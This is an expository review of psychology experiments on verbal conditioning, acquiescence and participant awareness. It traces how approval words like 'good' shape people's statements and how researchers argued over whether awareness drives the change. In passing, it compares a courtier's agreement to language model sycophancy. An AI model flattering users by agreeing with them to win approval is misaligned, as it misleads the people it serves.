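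This is better evidence of a change in opinion than anything in the conversation experiments, because nobody was voicing approval during the second questionnaire and it had no visible connection with the first. But few students can have held firm views about a second Aloha Week, so they may have first formed an opinion during the telephone call. Some may also have remembered their answers and repeated them to be consistent. Verplanck had noted that few of his partners were personally invested in what they were discussing, and he suspected that the results might be different for topics they felt deeply about.

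### What "good" tells the person who hears it

By the late 1960s Insko and Robert Cialdini had proposed an explanation of these results that did not require conditioning in Skinner's sense. They argued that respondents infer the interviewer's opinion from the word "good", and that the word also creates rapport, so respondents come to like the interviewer. Respondents who discover that someone they like holds a different view then move towards that view. On this account, the effect is ordinary social influence, like that of a friend who mentions an opinion, except that the interviewer reveals the opinion indirectly.

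Unlike a pure reward account, the account predicts that people can say what the interviewer thinks, and that the influence depends on how far that opinion is from their own and on whether they like the interviewer. In 1970, Ostrom and Goldstein pointed out in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes* that earlier studies had assumed people could identify the interviewer's opinion but had not measured whether they could, and set out to measure it.

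The experimenters recruited 92 women from introductory psychology classes at Ohio State University and kept the data from 90. Each woman met a friendly young man who seemed to be another participant but worked for the experimenters. A rigged draw made him the interviewer and her the respondent. To make her like him, the experimenters first gave her a questionnaire he had supposedly filled in, which matched her own answers on eight of ten descriptions of character and six of seven attitudes. The seventh attitude concerned pay television. A third of the women saw that he was extremely favourable to it, a third saw that he was extremely unfavourable, and the rest saw no answer.

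The two then sat on either side of a partition that blocked facial cues, and he read out twelve statements about pay television, half favourable and half unfavourable. He said "good" either whenever her answer favoured pay television or whenever it opposed it. She therefore earned approval by agreeing with some statements and disagreeing with others. Afterwards she estimated his attitude on the same scale he had supposedly used.

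The women thought the interviewer more favourable to pay television when he had approved of favourable answers, and less favourable when he had approved of unfavourable ones. This held even for women who had already seen his own answer on paper. The experimenters had made sure that these women noticed his answer and wrote it down, so they had little reason to look for other clues to his opinion. People therefore do infer something about a speaker's opinion from the answers he calls "good".

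Knowing the interviewer's opinion is only half of what Insko and Cialdini's account needs. Someone can recognise that opinion without being influenced by it, or can be influenced for another reason and also happen to work it out. Still, the finding makes it hard to call such respondents unaware. "He is in favour of pay television" does not describe the contingency, but for a woman who would like to get along with him, it works as a correlated hypothesis. If an experimenter asks her only whether she noticed when he said "good", she may answer no and count as unaware. Ostrom and Goldstein asked participants what the approval had meant to them as well as what the interviewer thought, which went further than just asking about the purpose of the study.

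The other half of the account is rapport, and there is some evidence that agreement is rewarding in itself, apart from any information it gives the listener. Gerald Clore and Barbara Baldridge proposed in 1968 that agreement acts as a large reward on topics a person finds interesting and a small one on dull topics. Lombardo, Tator and Weiss report in *Performance changes in human conditioning* that experiments comparing separate groups had supported this. For a more sensitive comparison, they rewarded 40 people for a simple response with agreement on one kind of topic or the other, and changed the size of the reward part-way through. The response in such experiments has nothing to do with the opinion, so people can't be performing it to conform to someone else's view. This suggests that people find agreement pleasant enough to work for, as Verplanck had assumed of his students' partners,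 but it doesn't show that this pleasure is what changes their opinions.

### Rewarding people for siding with a group

In all of these studies, people earned approval for having opinions or for taking one side. The Canadian psychologist Norman Endler came closer to conditioning agreement itself in a series of experiments in the mid-1960s. His participants answered questions after seeing made-up answers that they were told came from other members of their group. The experimenters rewarded some participants for giving the same answer as the group and others for giving a different one. Participants rewarded for agreeing went along with the group more, and those rewarded for disagreeing went along less.

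Endler's design tests agreement more directly than the telephone interviews do. In an interview about an Aloha Week, a respondent who wants approval only has to learn to favour the festival. Endler's participants had to match, or avoid, the group's answer, which changed each time, so agreement itself was the response class. Rewarding dissent made people agree less, so a general effect of encouragement can't explain the result.

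Participants may have learned how reliable the group was rather than acquired a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Suppose that someone answers a question, sees that the group disagrees, sides with the group anyway, and hears approval. If the approval comes from an experimenter who presumably has the answer sheet, it is evidence that the group was right. After ten such trials, a sensible person will trust the group. If the approval had followed disagreement instead, the same person would conclude that the group was unreliable, and in either case would probably say so if asked. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to reward agreement on matters of taste, where there is no right answer, or make it plain that the approval had nothing to do with correctness.

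Endler's experiments also split two roles that one person usually fills, with the group giving the answers to agree with and the experimenter giving the approval. A courtier agrees with a king in the hope of winning the king's approval, and in language model sycophancy, too, the approval comes from the person being agreed with. People may learn to agree more readily with someone who rewards them for it than with a third party, or they may become suspicious sooner because the motive is easier to see.

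### Interviewers who get the answer they mention

Whether respondents are aware matters less to survey researchers, whose interest is practical. If an interviewer says "good" only after answers on one side, the survey will overstate support for that side, whether respondents have changed their minds, are being polite or have worked out what the interviewer wants. An interviewer can avoid this by giving the same acknowledgement after every answer. Hildum and Brown's result suggests that "mm-hmm" is fairly safe if the interviewer can keep it neutral, but that a friendly "good" is not.

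But people also agree with interviewers who have not rewarded them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, a tendency to choose "yes" or "strongly agree" whatever the question is about. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, describe two common explanations. Respondents may feel that agreeing is more polite and smooths the conversation, or they may want to avoid the effort of thinking without making it obvious. Acquiescence is more common among people with less education, which fits the second explanation. It is also more common among Latino than among non-Latino white respondents in the United States, which the researchers connect with *simpatía*, a cultural value of being agreeable and avoiding confrontation.

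The study used interviews that test a draft questionnaire before a survey begins, in which the interviewer asks respondents how they understood each question. Some respondents heard a directive probe, which suggested a deliberately unlikely interpretation. For example, after a question about whether people should be judged by their own actions rather than their family's, the interviewer asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" Other respondents heard an open question about who they had pictured doing the judging. The researchers assigned respondents at random and analysed 67 interviews, 41 with directive probes and 26 with open ones.

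Respondents who heard the unlikely interpretation accepted it more than five times as often as respondents to the open questions came up with it themselves. Those who answered the open questions offered an interpretation of their own over four times as often as those who heard the unlikely one. The effect was stronger among people with less education, as the researchers had predicted. Contrary to what they expected, it was also stronger among younger people than older ones.

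The fivefold difference probably overstates how often people agreed to something untrue. As Conrad and colleagues acknowledge, it is easier to recognise a thought when someone describes it than to recall it unprompted, and some respondents may have had strangers in mind among other people. Even so, the interpretations were implausible by design, and respondents agreed to them when simply asked, without having received a "good" for accepting the previous one.

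In an experiment that uses approval to increase agreement, if every statement the interviewer reads out favours the same side, a respondent who is tired or polite will say "agree" more and more often, and the result will look like conditioning. Ostrom and Goldstein avoided this by wording half of their statements to favour each side, so that a woman who agreed with everything would have scored in the middle.

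## Had the people who changed worked out what was being approved?

Most of the early experimenters thought that participants had not worked out what was being approved. Thaver (1966), in *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, says that 29 of the 31 experiments Leonard Krasner reviewed in 1958 showed no evidence of awareness. Maxwell quotes a more cautious statement from Krasner's review, that over half of the studies had no aware participants. Cohen's experiment was typical in that none of its forty male patients had seemed aware of the rule. Adams (1957) reports that the patients who heard "good" began 44% of their first twenty sentences with "I" or "we" and 64% of their last twenty, while a control group went from 43% to 41%.

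### A few questions at the end

Experimenters had not always asked participants whether they had worked out the rule. Bulgarella (1965), in *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning*, recounts that Thorndike and a colleague, Rock, judged awareness in 1934 from the shape of the learning curve. They supposed that a person who grasped a rule would improve suddenly, so they took gradual improvement as a sign of learning without awareness. Another team soon told some participants the rule in advance and found that those participants also improved gradually. In 1952 Postman and Jarrett asked people to state the rule after every twenty words, and those who could not state it showed no measurable learning. In 1955 Philbrick and Postman used an easier rule, in which the right response to a word was its number of letters minus one. People who never managed to state that rule still improved significantly,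 though less than those who did.

In the experiments on approval, researchers usually interviewed people briefly after the session. Greenspoon asked his students four questions after a stretch without murmurs, so they had to remember a sound that had stopped some time before. Matarazzo and his colleagues asked people what they thought the experiment was for and why they thought so. According to Maxwell, they did not ask whether people had noticed any change in their own speech.

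Most of the secretarial students Rosenthal and colleagues tested thought the experiment was meant to assess their personality, a reasonable guess, since they had just filled in personality questionnaires. That answer does not show whether they had noticed the rule.

People may also suspect the rule but not report it. Suppose a patient thinks, around the thirtieth card, that the psychologist seems to like hearing about him. He starts a few more sentences with "I", hears "good" again, and carries on without giving it much thought. When someone asks him half an hour later what the experiment was about, he may have forgotten the idea, or may think it too obvious or too silly to mention. In either case, the researchers will classify him as unaware and count his extra "I" sentences as evidence that reward works without awareness.

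### Fifteen more questions

Saul Levin, who worked under Charles Spielberger, tested whether the evidence for unaware learning was a product of short interviews. In an experiment published in 1961, he gave sixty people a version of Taffel's sentence task, with "good" as the reward, and then asked them nineteen questions. The first four were the usual brief, general interview, and the other fifteen were more specific. Only three people (5%) counted as aware from their answers to the first four questions, but the full interview raised the number to nineteen (32%).

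Like earlier experimenters, Levin first set aside the three people whom the short interview had identified as aware and compared the other 57 with a control group. The 57 had increased their use of "we" significantly more than the controls. If he had stopped there, he would have reported conditioning without awareness. He then split the 57 into the 16 who had shown awareness only under longer questioning and the 41 who had shown none. The 16 had increased their use of "we" significantly more than the 41, who did not differ significantly from the controls.

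Bulgarella reports that some of Levin's participants noticed "good" after only one of the two pronouns, and that they used only that pronoun more. This makes the result more convincing, because if awareness merely went along with being alert or helpful, there would be no reason for the increase to be limited to the pronoun they had noticed.

Levin wrote that previously undetected awareness had "largely accounted for" the apparent learning, so it may not have accounted for all of it. Maxwell also reports that people who had not noticed the word "good" at all did not differ significantly from those judged aware. Levin thought that this might support conditioning without awareness. The support is weak, because a comparison between small groups can easily miss a real difference, but the finding is odd if participants were acting on a rule about "good".

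### Diamonds, rubies, pearls

In Taffel's task, a participant who has noticed the rule can state it in a few words. Plural nouns are a less obvious category, and participants may not be able to name it even in a long interview. Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961 and questioned his participants closely. As a group, those who heard "mmm-hmm" said significantly more plural nouns than the controls, but none of them could say that plural nouns prompted the sound, so the whole group was unaware by Greenspoon's standard.

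But Dixon reports that 34 of them thought the experimenter was studying their associations, meaning how one word led them to another. Eleven of these also believed that the murmur came when they stayed within a category and, as Maxwell describes it, that silence was a signal to switch categories. Those eleven showed a highly significant increase in plural nouns. Those who thought only that the experiment was about associations showed a moderate one. The people with no hypothesis did not differ significantly from the controls.

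Bulgarella illustrates the mistaken rule with a list of jewels. Someone says "diamonds" and hears a murmur. She concludes that jewels are welcome and goes on to "rubies", "pearls" and "emeralds", each of which gets another murmur. She has never thought about grammar, but people tend to keep the items in a list in the same form, so her rule leads her to say more plurals. If she had begun with "diamond", she would have heard nothing and moved on to another subject.

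Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a word is plural 80% of the time when the speaker stays in a category after a plural, 5% of the time when she stays after a singular, and 20% of the time when she changes category. If she stays or changes at random with equal probability, she will settle at 20% plural nouns. If she instead stays after every murmur and changes after every silence, the chance of a plural is 80% after a plural and 20% after any other word, and her share of plural nouns will settle at 50%. That is more than double, yet she would fail any test that asked her to name the rule.

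Dulany called her belief a correlated hypothesis. A critic could misuse this idea, by looking hard enough to find some belief in almost anyone and then claiming that it must have helped. Dulany guarded against this with a second experiment, a word association test in which he gave no approval. People who tended to associate in series answered plural nouns with plural nouns more often than those who tended to change category. So acting on the belief he had found in the first experiment would produce plurals.

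A wrong hypothesis that is close to the right one does not always help. In a 1963 experiment, DeNike and Spielberger divided participants into those who had the correct hypothesis, those who had some other idea that might have led them to give more of the approved words, and those who had neither. Only the people with the correct hypothesis improved significantly. A wrong rule helps to the extent that following it produces approved words, and staying in a category happens to produce many plural nouns.

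### Spielberger's conclusion

In 1962, Spielberger argued that earlier studies had reported learning without awareness because their interviews failed to detect awareness. In his view, people learned what the experimenter approved of and then used that knowledge. He found no evidence of conditioning among people who remained unaware after extended questioning.

Several experiments by his group supported him. Two used sentence tasks like Taffel's, one with 45 women and the other with 61 men. In both, the participants who could state the rule gave more of the approved pronouns, and the others showed no sign of learning. When he and DeNike repeated Greenspoon's experiment, the unaware students did not differ significantly from the controls. As in Dulany's experiment, nobody could state the correct rule, although everyone had noticed the reinforcer. At the end of the decade, *Awareness in Verbal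 Conditioning* described an objective test of awareness, meant to avoid others' criticisms of interviews. Again, only the aware participants improved.

These experiments leave little doubt that people who change are much more likely than others to be able to describe something close to the rule. But in nearly all of them the experimenters measured awareness after the session, so the participants might have become aware only then.

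### What an interviewer can suggest

Thaver pointed out that a person might realise the rule only because of the questioning. With enough different kinds of questions, perhaps everyone would eventually state it, even people whose speech had not changed, especially if the task was simple. An interviewer who asks whether "good" came after any particular kind of sentence suggests that it might have. In 1963, Krasner and Leonard Ullmann raised similar objections. They thought that interviews encouraged people to reinterpret what had happened, and noted that an experimenter could condition reports of awareness like any other speech.

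There is some evidence that what people report in the interview can vary independently of how much they learn. Dixon describes a 1963 experiment in which Moss gave people instructions designed to make them more or less ready to report awareness. The instructions changed how aware they seemed but not how much they were conditioned.

However, suggestion alone does not explain Levin's result. He asked all his participants the same questions, so if the questions had suggested the answer, people whose speech had not changed should have been as likely to give it as people whose speech had. Instead, the learning was concentrated among those who gave the answer.

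A more careful version of the objection does explain it. When an interviewer asks about pronouns, someone who has drifted into starting most sentences with "I" can remember doing so and infer the rule on the spot, whereas someone who used all six pronouns equally has no such pattern to infer it from. On this account the change in speech comes first and leads to the hypothesis, yet the results would look exactly like Levin's, including the tendency to report only the pronoun that had increased. Deciding between the two accounts requires a record of what people were thinking during the task, which DeNike later obtained by having participants write down their thoughts as they went along.

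Greenspoon made a related argument in 1963, in reply to Spielberger and DeNike. He proposed that a person's own words can act as discriminative stimuli, Skinner's term for cues in whose presence a response has been rewarded before. For example, a speaker says "diamonds" and the experimenter murmurs, then she says "rubies" and the experimenter murmurs again. After a while, having just said one jewel is enough to prompt the next, and the speaker need not believe anything about categories. When the experimenter later asks what happened, the speaker reviews her words, sees the run of jewels, and reports that she was supposed to stay in a category. Dixon considered this a more economical explanation of the correlated hypothesis, and concluded that the report would come after the learning and could not be used to predict it.

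Greenspoon's explanation accounts well for the run of jewels, but less easily for the difference between Dulany's two groups of believers. Both groups thought that associations mattered, and both presumably said words that led to other words, but the increase was larger among the people who had connected the murmur with staying in a category. Greenspoon could answer that the murmur had affected these people's speech more and so gave them more to describe. A single interview at the end cannot rule that out, but the answer makes his account very hard to test, because it treats whatever people report as a by-product of what they did.

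Dulany's comparison also has a weakness. The eleven people who linked the murmur to categories made up about a quarter of the group that heard it, so at most about ten people had no idea about associations. With so few people, finding no difference from a control group does not show that they learned nothing.

### People who had been told the rule

Critics worried that long interviews overestimated awareness. Interviews can also underestimate it, and researchers can test for this by questioning people who certainly know the rule.

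In 1967, Leon Levy had an accomplice tell sixteen people about the experiment before they took part. Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970) repeated the idea with eighty students at the University of Cincinnati in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*. Outside the laboratory, each student met another student who was secretly working for the experimenters. This accomplice only made small talk with half of them, but also told the other half that the experimenter seemed to want sentences beginning with "I" or "we", and that the accomplice had done pretty well after catching on. Each student then made up a hundred sentences, and heard "good" after the approved pronouns only from the twenty-first sentence to the seventieth. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what the students had been told asked them questions that Spielberger had helped to develop.

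The informed students had clearly understood the tip. They used "I" and "we" far more than the others in the first twenty sentences, before anyone had said "good". Yet eleven of the forty (27.5%) did not report the rule in the interview, even though an answer that mentioned only one of the pronouns counted as awareness. Among the students who had received no tip, 35% did not report the rule, which was not a significant difference. Levy, by contrast, had found that his informed participants reported awareness significantly more often than the others.

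Richman and colleagues suspected that the last thirty sentences, which earned no approval, had weakened the students' memory of the rule or their motivation to report it. But the accomplice's script ended with "Better not say I told you about it," so a simpler explanation is that some of the eleven may have kept quiet because they had been asked to. That would make 27.5% a poor estimate of how many ordinary participants conceal or forget what they know, but the result also shows how easily a person with a small social reason for silence can get through a long interview.

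If Levin's nineteen questions had missed a similar proportion of aware people, he would have identified only 19 of about 26, and the other seven would have been among his 41 "unaware" participants. An experimenter who finds slight learning among people judged unaware therefore has to consider whether a few undetected aware people produced it.

The same results also make it harder to argue that awareness is necessary for learning. Richman and colleagues suggested that more cooperative participants will both say "I" for the experimenter and explain the rule to the interviewer. Awareness and conditioning would then occur together even if neither depended on the other. This is plausible, but it does not fit well with findings on the need for social approval, the obvious measure of wanting to please. In Rosenthal's experiment, participants with a greater need for approval reported the rule less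 often and did not condition more strongly. Spielberger also found no relation between that need and performance among his 61 men.

### Verplanck changes the subject

Some behaviourists thought the whole discussion of awareness was a mistake. In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), Verplanck called the word a label for "an explanatory dead end". He thought that whether conditioning had occurred depended on how behaviour changed when rewards were given and withdrawn, regardless of what people said about it. To him, stating a rule was another behaviour, which an experimenter could reward separately from the behaviour the rule described.

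He and Stuart Oskamp had college students sort 110 picture cards into two piles and state, before placing each card, the rule they were following. The correct rule put pictures of a single object on the right and pictures of several on the left. The experimenters said "Right" to one group for placing the card correctly and to another group for stating the correct rule, wherever they placed the card. Once the students had succeeded ten times in a row, the experimenters began saying "Wrong" after four in every ten correct responses.

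The students rewarded for stating the rule then gave a workable rule on 94.2% of trials but placed only 76.8% of the cards correctly. Those rewarded for placing cards gave a workable rule on only 48.4% of trials but placed 71.8% of the cards correctly. Verplanck concluded that rewards could partly separate people's stated hypotheses from the behaviour those hypotheses were supposed to direct.

Guessing could explain why, in the second pair of figures, the students seem to have done better than their own rules allowed. There were only two piles, so a student following a useless rule would still put about half the cards in the right place. If the students followed a workable rule on 48.4% of trials and guessed on the rest, they should have placed about 74% correctly, slightly more than they did. Dixon notes that in 1963 Dulany showed Verplanck's finding to be a statistical artefact. Guessing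 can't explain the first pair of figures, but those show only that people may neglect a rule they can recite, particularly when they are rewarded for reciting it.

### Learning among people judged unaware

Some experimenters excluded the aware participants and still found learning. In 1961, Douglas Crowne and Bonnie Strickland used Greenspoon's task, excluded everyone who reported the correct rule, and still found significant conditioning in the rest. But they asked only five questions, one more than the short interview that missed sixteen of Levin's nineteen aware participants. They also excluded people only for knowing the correct rule, so anyone who was listing jewels would have stayed in. By that standard, Dulany would have excluded nobody from his own experiment and would have reported strong conditioning without awareness.

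In the same year, Frederick Kanfer and John McBrearty said "good" whenever people built a sentence around a hostile word rather than a neutral one. When the hostile words were intense, more people worked out the rule, and only those people learned. When the words were mildly hostile, fewer people worked it out, but some of those who didn't still learned. This may mean that approval can change what people say without their noticing the rule when the category is hard to recognize. But a vague category also makes it more likely that a partly correct guess, such as that the experimenter likes lively sentences, will lead people to the approved words, and an interviewer asking about hostility could easily overlook such a guess.

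Thaver rewarded some students for choosing hostile verbs and others for choosing neutral ones. Awareness significantly affected how much they learned, but the reward also affected the students judged unaware. The students were interviewed only after they had completed a second task, which gave them more time to forget what they had noticed during the first.

Bulgarella's own experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because she used a long, specific interview. Her participants worked at a monotonous task, and a particular response earned them a rest with a recorded joke. After she removed the aware participants, one group still gave significantly more of that response and differed from the controls. She argued that awareness matters when the reward is weak, such as a murmur, because people then have to work out what it refers to, but that a stronger reward could affect their responses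 without awareness.

A 1962 experiment counts against that explanation. Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys put people in a chamber heated to 105°F (about 41°C) and gave them a puff of cool air whenever they made a certain movement, for example of the face or mouth. Almost all said they had wanted the air very much, but only those who had worked out what triggered it made the movement more often.

Punishment provides a stronger case for conditioning without awareness. In 1955 Charles Eriksen and James Kuethe read people a list of words several times and asked for their first association to each. They gave an electric shock after the first response to certain words, and again whenever the person repeated that response. According to Bulgarella, they then used an intensive interview to separate participants with high awareness from those with low awareness. Both groups stopped giving the punished associations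 at about the same rate.

Their response times supported the distinction between the groups. The highly aware participants became slower on the words that had brought shocks, which fitted their account of holding back one answer while they looked for another. The less aware participants did not slow down. If they had been deliberately suppressing answers and hiding this from the interviewer, they should have slowed down too, because finding a replacement takes time. This gives a reason to believe them that does not depend on how well the interviewer questioned them. However, they may still have had some awareness, and a shock is very different from a murmur of approval.

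## Did awareness cause the change or accompany it?

People whose speech changed could usually state something close to the rule, and people whose speech stayed the same usually could not. Spielberger took this to mean that awareness produced the change: a woman notices that "good" follows "I" and so starts more sentences with "I". But approval may first strengthen her habit of saying "I", and she may work out the rule later from what she hears herself saying. Or, as Richman and colleagues suggested, cooperative people may both change more and report more, without either causing the other.

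An experimenter can test whether awareness causes the change by making participants aware of the rule. The students whom Richman and colleagues tipped off used "I" and "we" more than the others before anyone had said "good" to them, so knowing the rule is enough to change what people say. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* describes a similar test with a much simpler response. One visual stimulus signalled a puff of air to the eye, and many participants neither noticed the connection nor learned to blink selectively at the signal. Telling participants about the connection greatly increased both awareness and selective blinking. These results show that knowledge can change behaviour, but they do not rule out other causes.

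### Thoughts written between blocks of words

DeNike looked for evidence in the timing of awareness. In an experiment published in 1964, female undergraduates said words one at a time and heard "mmm-hmm" after each noun that referred to a person. After every block of 25 words, they wrote down their thoughts about the experiment, so DeNike did not have to rely on what they remembered at the end.

The women who never wrote down the rule used the approved nouns no more often than a control group did. The others worked out the rule at different times, so averaging their results block by block would have made sudden increases look gradual. DeNike aligned their records on the block in which each woman first wrote down the rule. Their use of the approved nouns stayed near its starting level before that block, rose during it, and remained higher afterward.

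Spielberger and DeNike based an argument on this result in 1966. If each murmur strengthened the response a little, the rise should begin before a woman can state the rule, and women who never state it should show at least a slight rise. Spielberger and DeNike found neither. They argued that a participant learns what brings approval, then changes her speech to the extent that she wants it. A later finding in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* supports this view. The experimenters varied the number of rewarded trials, and participants who had more of them did not perform better, though they should have if every "good" strengthened the response.

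DeNike's blocks of 25 words are too long to show which came first within a block. If a woman's speech shifted at the fifth word and she noticed the rule at the twentieth, both would fall in the same block. Chance could also have contributed to the jump. Someone who happens to say "teacher", "sister" and "doctor" in a row hears three murmurs and is more likely to spot the rule, so the block in which people catch on will tend to contain many approved nouns anyway. But chance can't explain why the rate stayed high in later blocks.

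Writing down their thoughts may also have changed what the women thought. Being asked repeatedly for thoughts about the experiment gave a woman reason to wonder about a murmur she might otherwise have ignored. Once she had written "maybe it's people", she was likely to test the idea. The control group wrote too, but that doesn't solve the problem, because they had no such rule to find. DeNike may have shown how people learn when they regularly stop to reflect, which Greenspoon's students did not do.

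### From a belief to an intention

Dulany proposed a more detailed account in 1962, with three steps between the murmur and the next response. A person first forms a reinforcement hypothesis, a belief about what brings the reinforcer and what it signifies. This leads to a behavioural hypothesis, a belief about what one is supposed to do, and that leads to a behavioural intention, the aim of doing it. The intention selects the response, and the two beliefs affect what people say only through that intention.

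The chain can break at any point. A man may realise that "good" follows his sentences about himself but take it as general encouragement, so he never concludes that he is supposed to say "I". Another may see what the experimenter wants but not want to do it. Both know the contingency, but Dulany's theory predicts that neither will change what he says. The theory can also explain why Mandler and Kaplan's participants said fewer plural nouns if they thought the murmur meant they were on the wrong track.

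Dulany questioned people about each step separately. In the version of his interview that Dixon used, participants reported whether the experimenter had said anything, whether it followed anything they did, whether it had any significance, whether they were supposed to say anything in particular, and finally how they had chosen their words. Judges graded the answers, giving the second-highest grade to a correlated hypothesis, such as the one Dulany's own participants had held about staying in a category. They therefore did not have to classify someone with such a hypothesis as simply aware or unaware.

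Performance correlated .36 with participants' beliefs about reward, .57 with their beliefs about what they were supposed to do, and .71 with their intentions. These measures can account for about 13%, 32% and 50% of the variation in performance, respectively (the squares of the correlations). The differences between the correlations were statistically significant.

The theory predicts this order because it holds that each belief affects performance only through the intention. A belief's correlation with performance should then equal its correlation with the intention multiplied by .71, the intention's own correlation with performance. No correlation can exceed 1, so neither belief can predict performance better than the intention does. To produce the observed figures, the belief about what one is supposed to do would have to correlate about .80 with the intention, and the belief about reward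 about .51. The belief about reward should be the weakest predictor because it is one step further from performance, and some people at each step don't go on to the next. If knowing the contingency had changed people's speech directly, we would have no reason to expect it to be the weakest predictor.

But a causal chain running the other way would produce the same pattern of correlations. Suppose that approval changes a woman's speech directly. When asked how she chose her words, she recalls saying "I" a lot and reports that she meant to. She infers from this that she was supposed to say it, and then guesses what the "good" was for. Each inference adds some error, so the correlations with what she actually said fall in the order Dulany found. The wording of the interview makes this more plausible, because asking people how they chose their words is close to asking what they did.

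### Are stated rules just more behaviour?

Behaviourists could go further and treat stating a rule as just another behaviour, as Verplanck did. A rule and the behaviour it describes might then increase together because the same approval strengthens both, and an interviewer who found them together would have found two effects of reward. Verplanck also complained that psychologists who appealed to awareness had said very little about how it could control behaviour. He distrusted the word "mediators" and put it in quotation marks when he reprinted his 1962 paper thirty years later under the title *Verbal Concept "Mediators" as Simple Operants*.

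Verplanck had some evidence that stated rules respond to reward. When experimenters said "Wrong" after every card, students took longer and longer to offer a rule, and the rules became odder, such as "can be used to carry opium". Eventually the students gave up. In another procedure, the experimenter approved of a rule five times in a row and then stopped, and did the same with three more rules. The students later kept returning to those four rules, even though none of them worked any longer.

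A cognitive psychologist can accept all of this. Anyone who hears that a guess is wrong will try another, and may well go back to one that used to be right. Verplanck's stronger evidence came from the card-sorting experiment he ran with Oskamp, in which the rules students stated did not seem to match where they put the cards. Verplanck wrote that the participant "does not carry out his intentions." If that was true, it seriously challenged Dulany's theory, in which only the intention selects a response.

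Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963 and got the same discrepancies. Hislop (1967), in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*, explains how they traced these to the cards and the way the objects on them were counted. The correct rule put single objects on the right and several objects on the left, but nearly half the cards were ambiguous. A rider on a horse, for example, could be one object or two. A student who stated the correct rule, counted one object and put the card on the right would seem to have broken it if the experimenter had counted two.

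Suppose, to use invented figures, that 48% of the cards are ambiguous and that the student and the experimenter interpret half of those differently. A student who always states and follows the correct rule will still get 24% of the cards wrong. The students whom Verplanck rewarded for stating the rule gave a workable one on 94.2% of trials and misplaced 23.2% of the cards. Ambiguity could therefore produce nearly all of their apparent failure to follow the rules they stated.

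Verplanck's counting method created a discrepancy in the other direction because it made no allowance for lucky guesses. Students rewarded for placing cards correctly were bound to appear more accurate than their rules.

After correcting for both faults, Dulany and O'Connell found that the students in their own experiment had placed 73.7% of the cards correctly, compared with the 62.7% predicted from the students' stated rules. They called the remaining difference non-significant. They also reported that on each trial the student placed the card according to the stated rule.

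Hislop objected that the test they had used was weak, and a difference of about that size was significant in Hislop's own data from 22 people. They had also scored each rule as either perfect or no better than chance, although some wrong rules sort 60% or 70% of the cards correctly. Giving partial credit for those rules would raise the predicted figure, so the scoring may have made the remaining difference look too large. Hislop also questioned the agreement between rules and placements, because students apparently saw each card before stating their rule and so could decide where to put it and then make up a rule to fit.

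To find out whether this mattered, Hislop had students at McMaster University sort pictures of cartoon animals under time pressure. Cards with two or more animals of the same species belonged in one category and all other cards in the second. Some students pressed a button to choose a category as fast as they could, then explained their choice. Hislop worked out how often each stated rule would have sorted the cards correctly, allowing partial credit. The students who chose first got more cards right than their rules would have, even though nearly every choice agreed with the rule they gave for it. Students who had to state the rule before placing the card showed no such difference.

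Dulany and O'Connell had therefore removed the evidence that people act against their own stated rules, but had not shown that the rules produced the actions. When rushed, Hislop's students used features of the pictures that they left out of their explanations, though they may have noticed those features and not thought to mention them. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt DeNike's method. If people sort by rule when they have to state one first, women who write down a theory before the next block of words may be more likely to choose their words by it.

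### Naming colours between trials

If people change their speech by testing hypotheses, giving them less chance to think should reduce the change. Dixon and William Oakes tested this in 1965 by having some participants name a series of colours during the ten seconds between trials.

Participants who named colours between trials learned as much as those who had nothing to do. In the group with nothing to do, participants with a better idea of what earned approval had learned more, although Dulany's three measures did not fall into the order he had reported. Among the colour-namers, none of the three measures was significantly related to learning. Dixon and Oakes concluded that approval could strengthen a response without conscious hypotheses.

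This is better evidence than another correlation because the experimenters interfered with participants' thinking and looked for an effect. But Hislop pointed out that they questioned participants only after the last trial. Naming colours may have made participants forget ideas they had used a few minutes earlier, and vague reports will correlate poorly with learning even if accurate ones would have correlated well. The colour-namers could also have thought about the rule while a card was in front of them.

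Dixon then ran a larger version with 160 students at the University of Hawaii. Each card showed two verbs, and the student chose one and said its past tense. The experimenter said "good" to some students for regular verbs such as "located" and to others for irregular ones such as "sank", while control groups heard nothing. Half the students named colours between cards, one a second for eight seconds. Dixon chose that pace after a pilot study in which a slower one made no difference to awareness.

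The main result of 1965 did not hold up in Dixon's own follow-up, where colour-naming reduced learning as well as awareness. The learning that remained among the colour-namers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The link between awareness and learning also persisted where it had been strong. Among students rewarded for regular verbs, the belief about what they were supposed to say correlated .59 with learning when they had free time and .64 when they named colours.

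Dixon still thought that awareness and learning were partly independent. Colour-naming accounted for 11.8% of the variation in awareness scores and 5.1% of the variation in learning scores, which suggested to him that it had reduced awareness about twice as much as learning. But these percentages depend on how accurately awareness and learning are measured, and the two measures, a grade for an interview and a count of verbs, are too different to compare in this way.

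Dixon had a better argument from the irregular verbs. Students rewarded for them had learned about as much as those rewarded for regular verbs, but awareness was a poor predictor of which of them had learned. With free time between cards, the three correlations for regular verbs were .52, .59 and .67, in exactly Dulany's order. For irregular verbs they were .22, .15 and .50. Dixon suggested that students could easily hear a repeated "-ed" but had no such clue to irregular verbs, so approval may have changed their choices first and the interview may then have prompted them to work out why. With only twenty students in each group, however, correlations of .52 and .22 could easily differ by chance.

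### Obliging the experimenter

By the early 1970s some psychologists thought that the cognitive side had won. Brewer (1972) took this view in *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter sent with a review that found no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans. But even if awareness comes first, it does not explain why people act on it, since a student who realises that the experimenter likes plural nouns gets only another murmur for saying them.

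In 1962, Martin Orne suggested that participants want to help science by being good subjects, so they look for signs of what the study is meant to find. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, by Corneille and Lush, recounts that he had noticed people would carry out boring and even unpleasant tasks for an experimenter because they assumed there must be a good reason. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal the experimenter's hypothesis, including the procedure, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and whatever participants have heard from their friends.

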